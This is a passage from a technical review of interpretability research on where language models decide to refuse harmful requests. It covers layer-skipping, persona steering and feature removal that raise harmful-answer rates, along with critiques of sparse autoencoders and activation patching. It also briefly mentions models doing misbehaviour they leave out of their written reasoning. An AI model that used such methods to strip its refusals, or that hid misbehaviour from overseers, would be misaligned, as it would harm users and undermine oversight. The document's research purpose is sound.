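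Suppression neurons may or may not be cancelling an earlier prediction. They are far more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress, so a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines several imperfect estimates, some for and some against a token, to get a better calibrated one. The neuron's contribution would be cancellation if it responds to the model's earlier prediction of a year, and addition if it responds directly to the words that make a year likely. The output weights show which tokens a neuron suppresses, but not whether it responds to the earlier prediction or to those words.

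At least some of these neurons probably matter to the output. Most of the late neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2 promote or suppress particular tokens in this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that disabling the recurring neurons changed the model's predictions much more than disabling all the others.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the last layer that has almost no direct effect on any token's score. It makes the final vector longer, and the rescaling step before the output then shrinks all the scores by the same proportion. If "Bet" led "Quit" by 2 points, halving every score would reduce the lead to 1 and the probability of "Bet" from 88 to 73 per cent. This effect is not specific to "Bet", and it can never put "Quit" ahead, though the drop in probability would look like late restraint on a graph.

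### Danger that a model registers and ignores

The most detailed evidence on how later layers affect refusal comes from *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), a study of models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. One of these, FlexiDepth, is a version of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B chat model that can skip any of layers 17 to 32 (counting from 1). On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 8 per cent of the time and FlexiDepth 42 per cent.

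The extra harmful answers don't seem to come from a failure to detect harmful prompts. Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. At layer 16, before any skipping starts, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95 per cent of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer.

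A defender of the inhibition account could say that inhibition failed to trigger in these 62 cases. The cases fit the expression reading equally well, in which later layers failed to turn a verdict into a refusal. Some may be neither kind of failure, since probes like this can respond to the wording of a request.

Li and Harris then made the model skip or run a single later layer while it read the prompt. They counted a change only if two automatic judges agreed on it. Skipping one layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running one layer that the model would have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change.

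The seven changed answers show that a later layer can decide the outcome after danger is detectable in earlier layers, which supports the causation premise. Those seven prompts may have been borderline cases, though, where almost any disturbance would change the answer. The 170 unchanged answers are evidence against a veto located in any one layer, because skipping that layer should have produced many more harmful answers. A veto spread over several layers could still work with one of them skipped.

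Another test gives a better idea of which layers are important. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 50 per cent of the prompts in this test. Making it run layer 18 or layer 20 whenever it read a prompt reduced this to 22 per cent. Layer 23 reduced it only to 47 per cent, and layer 32 had no effect. These percentages are all rounded multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts. In that case, running layer 23 reduced the number of harmful answers by one, and running layer 18 or layer 20 reduced it by nine.

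Layers 18 and 20 are only slightly past the middle of the network. If refusal depended on a last-moment veto, the final layers should have mattered most. Restoring certain other layers made harmful answers more common, so the later layers don't all reduce harmful answers.

In one example, Li and Harris also moved a danger signal into a harmless request. They replaced the layer-16 state for a request to teach developers to repair security flaws with the one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model replied that it was "not capable of providing tutorials" but offered an outline of how to make the repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this partial refusal.

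The later layers therefore responded to something already present at layer 16, which counts against pure addition. Neither this example nor the layer tests varied a tendency to comply, so they can't rule out cancellation. But the simplest reading is that the later layers express the earlier verdict, because this requires only the verdict that the probe found and the middle layers that pass it on. All of this evidence comes from a Llama model altered to skip layers, and the unaltered model may depend less on layers 18 and 20.

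### Whether reading the prompt settles the matter

In the same study, Li and Harris compared the effect of running all the layers while FlexiDepth read the prompt with the effect of running them all while it wrote the answer:

| When the model runs all its layers | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42% | 12% |
| While reading the prompt | 10% | 28% |
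| While writing the answer | 36% | 5% |
| Throughout | 8% | 7% |

Reading the prompt in full removed most of the harmful answers, while writing the answer in full removed few. These results might suggest, but do not establish, that early processing determines whether the model gives a harmful answer, leaving no role for a late veto.

However, "early" here means early in the text. The pass that reads the prompt also produces the first word of the answer, so restoring the skipped layers during reading also restores the late layers that choose between "I" and "Here". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that a chat model that doesn't reason before answering has to decide at this point whether to refuse. A veto in layer 30 at the last token of the prompt would therefore be counted in the table as prompt reading. The result is evidence against a veto after the model has begun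 to answer, but not against one inside the first pass. Only the layer-by-layer test, which peaks at layers 18 and 20, provides evidence about a veto inside that pass.

In the last column, full reading by itself more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests, and full writing brought them back down. Layers that run during writing may therefore undo some unnecessary refusals, which is the reverse of the inhibition account. Alternatively, the model may work badly when it runs all its layers in one phase and skips them in the other.

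Models that reason before answering can lose a refusal signal between reading a request and starting to reply. Yang and colleagues, who found deep layers pushing against refusal words in such a model, also measured a refusal signal averaged over all layers. While the models read a harmful request, the signal was fairly similar to that in ordinary chat models from the same family. At the first word of the reply, it fell sharply in the reasoning models but stayed high in the chat models. Some of this gap must come from the words themselves, because the reasoning models' first word was usually "Okay" and the chat models' was often "I".

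The first word of a reply affects what follows. When Yang and colleagues made the reply begin with "Safety", harmful answers fell from 37 to 4 per cent in one reasoning model and from 49 to 20 per cent in another. These models apparently still had the information they needed to refuse. The more natural reading is that an assessment of the prompt had failed to influence the reply, and starting with "Safety" helped it do so. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models began with an urge to comply that "Safety" then cancelled.

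### Refusals that take shape late

In some models, the largest difference between refusing and complying appears in the late layers. Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but layer 0 use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the layer's 128 small feedforward networks.

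Harmful requests moved the model's internal state in almost the same direction in every language tested. At layer 11, the direction for English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for the Indian languages. The difference between the model's states when it refused and when it complied was nearly at right angles to this harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The size of that difference grew from about 2 at layer 4 to 14 at layer 11 and 82 at layer 18. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth anyway, so the growth exaggerates how late the refusal appears.

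A refusal signal at right angles to the harm signal need not come from a separate late process, because a layer can read one direction and write another. A layer that turns a verdict into words has to do something like this. The useful evidence comes from changing the harm signal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during every step of writing, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4 per cent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 per cent of the harmful cases.

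The same change worked on 93 per cent of the harmful requests at layer 8, 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. Whether the model would refuse was therefore largely settled by about layer 12, although the biggest changes came in later layers. This pattern matches a decision made in earlier layers and expressed in later ones.

Kompella and Mahajan argue that the refusal builds up over many written tokens and can't come from a single forward pass. In their test, adding the harm direction once at layer 10 made a refusal word more likely in the next few layers, but the effect was gone by the last layer. This is weak evidence, because even without the change, the log probability of a refusal word at the output was about −38, far below one in a trillion. Sarvam, the model they tested, normally writes out its reasoning before answering, so it was presumably about to write something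 else.

Some late neurons seem to acquire their role in refusal through chat training. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) identified the 0.1 per cent of feedforward neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Disabling these neurons reduced refusals by more than half in six of eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. In the two small models they examined layer by layer, most of these neurons were in the last tenth of the network.

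Herring and colleagues found similar late neurons in the base versions of the models, before chat training. Changing these neurons' activity altered what a base model wrote about, for example, picking a lock, but didn't make it refuse. They conclude that chat training turned an existing ability to tell harmful text from harmless text into a gate for refusal.

The contrast between base and chat models is less clear than this suggests. The smallest base model refused only 2 per cent of the harmful prompts before any neurons were disabled, so disabling them could hardly reduce its refusals. In the largest base model, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, disabling neurons reduced refusals from 35 to 21 per cent. The search also ranks neurons by the raw difference in their activity, which would favour the late layers if neurons there are generally more active.

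These results fit all three kinds of late layer, so they don't show whether later layers cancel an earlier tendency. The neurons distinguish harmful from harmless text even in base models, which makes expression more likely, because the chat model then only needs to attach refusals to a distinction it already has.

Late layers can also control how a model words a refusal. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), changing a group of features at layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shifted some of its replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to "This is a dangerous request". This seems to have changed the wording without changing the model's judgement of the request.

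Some late effects are even weaker evidence of when a model decides. In a 64-layer model, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested how far a change at each layer could shift the first word of a reply towards the word the model gave in a different condition. Changes up to layer 24 had little effect, and changes from about layer 51 onward moved the word most of the way. But a change at the last layer moves it all the way by definition, because that layer's state fixes the output. A layer can therefore have a large effect on the word just because it is close to the end.

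The form of the answer also matters. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused much less when they had to answer hazardous questions with a single letter. The tendency to refuse seems to have been missing in this format, rather than overcome by a tendency to answer. If it had been overcome, removing the refusal direction should have made the correct letter more likely, but the letter's probability stayed essentially unchanged. The same intervention did make refusal words less likely on open-ended questions that the models usually refused.

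### Late processes that work against refusal

A late veto could also cancel a refusal. In Sarvam's last layer, the feedforward part raises the score of a refusal word by about 9.5 points and the attention part lowers it by 8.9, according to an estimate based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part would affect the score. Halving the attention part's output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had answered before, with little loss of fluency.

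Within a layer, attention runs before the feedforward part and can't respond to what that part will add, so it isn't a veto, even though the two figures nearly cancel. The opposition also comes first in Qwen3-30B, a second model that Kompella and Mahajan examined, where the opposing attention is in layer 40 and the strongest push towards refusal is in layer 47.

The later push might be a response to the earlier opposition. That would be much closer to the inhibition account, in which a later process corrects an early pull away from refusal. But if the correction were complete, halving the opposition in Sarvam would have made little difference, because the feedforward part would have reduced its push to match. Instead, refusals rose considerably. The results look more like addition, perhaps with partial correction. To test for partial correction, researchers would have to weaken the attention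 and measure what the feedforward part then adds.

A model's persona can suppress refusal too. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) report that strengthening an internal direction for a compliant persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. More than half of the resulting replies were neither refusals nor harmful, and many of these were incoherent or off topic. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so strengthening it did not simply subtract the refusal signal.

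Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late, affecting whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. When they removed the persona direction at layer 20, the refusal rate returned to 96.8 per cent, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left it at 1.6 per cent. But layer 20 is also where they had added the persona, so removing it there mostly undoes their own change. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because the persona had not yet been added.

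The results from deeper layers are more informative. When the researchers removed the persona at layer 22, refusals returned to 86 per cent, but removing it at layer 24 brought them back only to 50 per cent. Within four layers, much of the persona's influence had evidently spread beyond the original direction. The researchers also tested strengthening the refusal direction while leaving the persona in place. This left refusals at 3 per cent when done at layer 14, but raised them to 66 per cent when done at layers 22 and 24.

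A persona can stop an earlier refusal signal from reaching the output. But the researchers added the same persona vector to every prompt, so its strength did not depend on how close the model was to refusing. The vector was therefore an added push, even if later layers used it to block the refusal. Because the researchers used strong steering, the experiment also doesn't show that personas block refusals when the model runs normally.

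### Declining as the default

Anthropic described a circuit in 2025 that reverses the inhibition account. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. Features for being unable to answer appear to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. For this question, other features push in parallel towards naming a sport, but the features for declining outweigh them when the effects are added together.

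When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer inhibit the features for declining, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this by activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, an unknown name, and the model answered with a seemingly random sport. Clear effects required strong interventions, and some interventions didn't work. For example, activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

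This is real inhibition of a default, and it is the best evidence in a chat model that one internal process can hold back another, but it is not a veto as defined here. For Jordan, the features for declining were inactive or only weakly active, so recognizing the name seems to have kept the tendency to decline from forming. Similar evidence comes from other models, where features for an unfamiliar name disrupt the attention heads that usually carry facts about the name to the last token, which keeps an answer from forming.

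The default also concerns what the model knows, and Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a dangerous request differently. The researchers asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Features for that danger activated general features for harmful requests, which in turn activated features for refusing, so the refusal resulted from an earlier recognition of harm. The researchers' diagrams leave out much of what the model computes, so a suppressed tendency to write the advertisement could have gone unnoticed, but the refusal can be explained without one.

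## How far sparse autoencoder features can carry a causal claim

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only summarises a layer's activity, and its features need not be the parts that later layers use, even if the summary is good. The claim that risky features come before safe ones assumes that each feature is a part of the model, with a place among its layers and an effect on its choices.

For each token, training compares the layer's state x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. It then adjusts the SAE to make this loss as small as possible on average:

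loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, assuming each feature's direction has length 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty on that sum. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead.

Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss depends on the model's answer or on anything a later layer does. Suppose a state has a component of length 10 that has no effect on later layers, and a perpendicular component of length 1 that determines whether the model answers "Bet" or "Quit". Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, while leaving out the second adds only 1. If the sparsity weight λ is 2 or more, the SAE minimizes its loss by leaving out the component that determines the answer.

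The penalty can also merge features that the model uses separately. If two perpendicular features, one for a low balance and one for a recent loss, are each active at strength 1, together they add 2 to the sum in the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same state at a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training may therefore produce the merged feature if the two often occur together.

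### Clear labels from random networks

A feature with a clear label may still have nothing to do with what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to tell correctly marked examples from wrongly marked ones.

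In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters). When the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise, the scores fell to about chance. A random network presumably still preserves some patterns in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for a word such as "lost" in a network that has learned nothing.

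Features became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. Training therefore changes the features in a way that the usual label scores mostly do not reflect.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data in which each state combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

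The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. In one test, they swapped features to change a single fact, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. SAEs whose feature directions were kept near their random starting points scored 0.73, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72.

That result is less damning than it looks, because "near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Training could still turn a direction by up to 37 degrees. When the directions were completely fixed, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

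Even those scores are high for random directions. The test trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and among tens of thousands of directions it can apparently find a combination that carries information about the country. A successful swap therefore shows that the chosen features jointly carry that information, but not that the model uses each one as a unit.

### Different dictionaries for the same layer

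If features were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activates the feature and in what it adds to the reconstruction.

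Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent of their features. SAEs trained on a much smaller Pythia model shared 42 per cent, and across nine SAEs about 35 per cent of the features appeared in just one. Some of the unshared features also had clear labels. An older type of SAE was more consistent, so the inconsistency depends partly on the design.

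Unshared features may matter less than their number suggests. According to a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, summarised in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), they carry little information and fall within small sets of dimensions that recur from one SAE to another. Different SAEs may therefore capture the same region of the layer's activity but split it along different axes. If so, the claim that layer 26 contains information about risk would still hold, but a count of risky features would remain unreliable, since one SAE could divide the region into three features and another into eight.

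An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when few of its features match those of an SAE trained on more data. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the larger run, but only 29 per cent of the features matched. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2 per cent of the features matched.

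The count also depends on how large a dictionary researchers choose. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain their GPT-2 findings in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

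"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports that adding some features from larger SAEs to smaller ones improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAEs were missing information. The paper also describes a second SAE trained on the feature directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, Germany and famous people. These decompositions accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the large SAE's features remained unexplained. But if the Einstein feature is partly a combination, a feature labelled "reckless bet after a loss" could be one too.

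### Tests against simpler methods

There might still be reason to trust SAEs if they did something useful that simpler tools can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main comparison, the SAE probes did better on 2.2 per cent of the tasks. They also had no overall advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

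One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but much less well when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not activate on the French phrase at all. A "risk" feature could also depend on the wording of one slot-machine prompt.

The poor performance of sparse autoencoder features as detectors is only indirect evidence about a model's units. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the true units might give a probe little advantage, because ordinary probes already have access to the whole state.

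In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly.

### Counting one direction several times

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. If layer 20 adds a direction to the residual stream and nothing removes it, the SAEs for layers 25 to 31 can each learn a feature for it, producing seven features from one addition.

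Refusal is a real example of a direction visible at many depths. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal states of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with each model's refusal direction. States on harmful prompts resembled the direction more than states on harmless prompts did, and the resemblance grew steadily up to the layer where the researchers had measured the direction. Dictionaries for many of these layers could therefore contain a version of the same signal.

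Double counting alone would inflate risky and safe features alike. It can distort their order if the dictionaries also divide the directions differently. In this invented example, the stream contains one risky direction and one safe one throughout:

| Layers | Risky features in each dictionary | Safe features in each dictionary | Total risky | Total safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 28 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
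| 29 to 31 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

On a chart, risk would dominate the earlier layers and safety the later ones, although nothing in the model had changed between them.

An SAE can also miss a direction that persists into later layers. States tend to get longer with depth. If a state doubles in length while its risk component stays the same, that component's share of the squared length falls to a quarter of what it was. Templeton and colleagues rescaled states to a standard average size before training their SAE. If researchers do this at every layer, reconstructing the risk component reduces the error less in later layers, so the SAEs trained there may leave it out. The risk features would then seem to end at layer 28 even though the component was still present in the model's states.

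Dictionaries are also more reliable at some depths than at others. In the models where Paulo and Belrose compared layers, dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed at a fairly steady rate across the middle layers, but agreed less in the earlier layers and the last one. A difference between layers 30 and 31 of a 32-layer model could therefore reflect the dictionaries more than the model.

### Labels taken from the outcome

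Researchers may call a feature "safe" because it is more active in games that the model quits than in games that end in bankruptcy. The label then records only a correlation with the outcome. Kantamneni and colleagues selected features by a rule of this kind, ranking each by

|average activity in one class − average activity in the other|

The best single feature for recognising headlines from the Obama administration was active on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. Another feature, which helped tell AI-written text from human text, responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space.

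The slot machine experiment has similar problems. For a given prompt, the model's state just before a one-word answer is the same whether the program then randomly picks "Bet" or "Quit". Any difference between the average states for the two answers must therefore come from differences between the prompts. For instance, the balance shrinks in a game heading for bankruptcy, so a feature for small amounts of money could be labeled "risky" whatever its effect on the choice.

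In the last few layers, a feature may also be active simply because "Quit" is the likely next word. It would then look like a safe feature even if much earlier layers had already determined that the output would be "Quit". But the same process should produce late features for "Bet", so it can't by itself explain why safe features would come later than risky ones.

The number of features to test adds to the difficulty. Seven dictionaries of 131,072 features contain about 918,000 in all. If every one were active often enough to test, about 9,200 would pass a 1 per cent significance threshold by chance. Statistical corrections can deal with these false positives, but they can't remove a real correlation with the balance.

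Prakash and colleagues checked labels of this sort against human judgement. They assigned refusal features to types of harm according to the prompts that activated them, then asked three people to choose types for each feature based on its description and the texts that activated it most. The two sets of labels agreed only 13 per cent of the time. The people could choose several types or none, which may have made agreement harder, but 13 per cent is still very low.

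### Finding concepts and following them across layers

The case for SAEs is stronger when they are used to find concepts nobody thought to look for. In a 2025 position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend them for this and advise against using them to act on known concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues made one such discovery in a well-known dataset of sentences that people had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, yet it was active on many sentences labeled grammatical. Most of these turned out to be ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe could also find the labeling errors, but the feature had drawn the researchers' attention to them. A risky feature in layer 26 could likewise be valuable as a reason to run an experiment.

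Cross-layer dictionaries address double counting directly. In 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers at once:

state at layer 25 ≈ constant + f₁ × (direction 1 at layer 25) + f₂ × (direction 2 at layer 25) + …

The equation for layer 26 uses the same f's with different directions. A concept that persists from layer 25 to layer 31 can therefore count as one feature, even if its direction changes from layer to layer. Its direction is longest at the layer where it contributes most.

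A crosscoder can create a new problem for claims about order. If it computes f₁ from all layers together, a signal that first appears in layer 31 can affect the feature's value at layer 25. To establish what came first, researchers would need a version that estimates each feature without using later layers. The other doubts may also remain, since Korznikov and colleagues did not test their random baselines on crosscoders.

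Another option is to match the features of separately trained SAEs in neighbouring layers. One study did this for Google's Gemma 2 models. But Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same random seed, which may have made the features easier to match.

Researchers at Goodfire propose going back to the model's own neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in the feedforward networks are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Each neuron adds its output at only one layer, so a count of neurons wouldn't include the same addition seven times. Researchers would still have to find out which neurons affect the bet.

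### Refusal features that become active when others are removed

Prakash and colleagues tested whether features cause refusal by removing them and checking whether the models still refused. They started with features close to the refusal direction and narrowed them down by their effect on the first word of the reply. Removing the chosen features led to harmful answers on about 70 per cent of the prompts for Llama and a third for Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features had no such effect on Llama and led to harmful answers on only five prompts for Gemma.

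This is good evidence that the chosen features, taken together, affect refusal. Only some of them had labels related to harm, and many had labels related to programming or punctuation, so counting features with safety-related names would have missed many of them.

The features also interacted. Llama had 110 selected features, and 77 of them were inactive on harmful prompts where they were supposed to matter. Yet when the researchers removed only the active ones, the number of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372. They concluded that dormant features become active and compensate when others are removed.

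If that is right, a map of the features that are normally active is incomplete, and removing features one at a time can make each look less important than it is. The dormant features seem to back up the earlier refusal features. Nothing in the result suggests that they respond to a tendency to comply, so it doesn't amount to a late veto.

The location of the dormant features complicates the backup explanation. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on system tokens, and about 97 per cent of those did so at the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so features active there can't be reacting to the request's content, though they may be reacting to the removal itself. They could still influence the reply, because attention can carry information from the marker to later tokens. When the researchers strengthened such features in Gemma, the model called meditation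 harmful and, at higher strengths, refused to discuss it.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic, which scaled SAEs to a production model, no longer makes a full decomposition its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and tracing its cause.

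Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down and investigators need to explain incidents that have already happened. It has also proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while methods that translate internal activity into text look more promising. Lindsey does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

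One of these methods, the natural language autoencoder, has the same gap between training objective and use as an SAE. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward a faithful explanation, so the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

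### Controls for a claim about layer order

To show that risky features come before safe ones, researchers would first have to show that the order doesn't depend on a particular SAE dictionary. They could train several SAEs for each layer, with different seeds and sizes, and check whether the same order recurs. They could also run the analysis on a model with random weights and on SAEs with fixed random directions. If the order appears there too, the method is producing it.

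The "risky" and "safe" labels need their own checks. Researchers could shuffle the outcomes among the games and repeat the selection to see how many features in each layer get these labels by chance. Comparing prompts with the same balance and recent results would reduce the most obvious confounds. Researchers should then test the selected features on new games with different wording, and with answer words other than "Bet" and "Quit".

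To avoid double counting, they could measure what each layer adds along a feature's direction d, using the running sum from the start of the report:

contribution of layer n = d · (aₙ + mₙ)

If layer 12 adds 4 to the residual stream along a given direction and later layers add nothing, the value is still 4 at layer 31. The formula shows this as one addition, whereas separate dictionaries for each layer could show it as twenty features. The analysis would have to start at the first layer, and it could miss a signal that later layers rewrite in a different direction, so a cross-layer dictionary would be a useful second check.

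Each feature also has to affect the choice at its ordinary strength, and has to affect it more than random active features of the same size do. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour, so researchers could use those connections to help choose which features to test.

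Finally, the same analysis should include a choice with no risky option, such as tea or coffee, because GPT-2 and Pythia show late suppression on ordinary text. If features for the rejected drink also tend to appear in earlier layers than features for the chosen one, the order in the slot-machine study may have nothing to do with risk.

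## What activation patching shows about where a decision is made

Activation patching changes a model's internal activity and measures the effect on the answer, so it can support causal claims that a feature's label can't. But if patching a layer changes the answer from "Bet" to "Quit", that doesn't show that the model decides at that layer, because the difference between the two answers may have arisen much earlier and only passed through the patched state.

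### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that lead to different answers, such as a harmful request it refuses and a harmless one it answers, and copy one component's output from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying a component's output from the refused run into the harmless one tests whether that output is sufficient for refusal there, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for the original refusal.

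Suppose that component A responds to dangerous subjects, component B responds to requests for instructions, and a later component C turns their signals into a push to refuse. The harmful prompt activates both A and B, and the harmless prompt activates neither. The table scores a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0:

| Rule for C | Harmless run, A copied from harmful run | Harmful run, A copied from harmless run | Interaction |
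|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if A and B are both active | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse if either is active | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Add half a point for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A is necessary but not sufficient if C needs both signals, and sufficient but not necessary if C needs only one. Under all three rules, copying C's output into the harmless run produces a full refusal. C detects nothing by itself, but its output already contains the result of what A and B computed.

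The last column comes from Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, who combine the two patched runs with the two ordinary ones:

interaction = harmful run − harmless run with A copied in − harmful run with A replaced + harmless run

The same gap appears between the results of the two kinds of patching. When the prompts differed by a single word, both ranked a model's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. A list of the "most important" heads can therefore depend heavily on the direction in which the researchers copied activations.

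COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) describes detectors that look necessary but not sufficient for refusal. In gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer model, removing features that were active only on harmful prompts made refusals disappear. Adding the same features to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high strengths. A later component may need a second signal, or the researchers may have added the features in a form that later layers couldn't use.

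Refusal can also be redundant, like the rule that needs only one active component. When Li and Harris skipped single layers, most refusals didn't change. Prakash and colleagues found dormant refusal features that became active when others were removed. In such a model, testing one part at a time could make every part look unnecessary, even if removing several together would end the refusals.

### Replacement values and metrics

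The replacement value determines what a patch tests. If researchers replace a state from "The Colosseum is in" with one from "The Louvre is in", they test what depends on the landmark. If they use a state from the Italian version of the sentence instead, they test what depends on the language. Setting the state to zero removes all the information in it. Zero has no special meaning for most components, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer values from a closely matched prompt.

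Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common replacement values on one scale. For a unit that helps a model judge whether a statement is true, a dose of 1 is its normal activity on a true statement and −1 is its activity on the matching false one. At 0, halfway between them, the unit doesn't favour either answer. Here are the doses for two invented pairs of statements, assuming that the unit's average activity over all statements is 4:

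| Activity on true and false statement | Copy from false statement | Replace with average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 and 5 | −1 | −3 | −11 |

For the pair with similar activity, setting the unit to zero is eleven times as strong an intervention as swapping in the other statement's value. Researchers who think they have removed a signal may instead have reversed it and made it much stronger.

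The measured effect of a patch also depends on the metric. If "Bet" and "Quit" have equal logits, adding 2 to the logit for "Bet" raises its probability from 50 to 88 per cent. If "Bet" already leads by 4, the same addition raises its probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore trust the difference between the two logits most, though even this can mislead. If a model nearly always bets and a patch damages it so badly that it chooses at random, it will quit half the time, which looks like restraint. Lee and colleagues found that their slot-machine model stopped more often after they patched in safe features, and such damage could explain part of the increase.

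### States that the model doesn't normally produce

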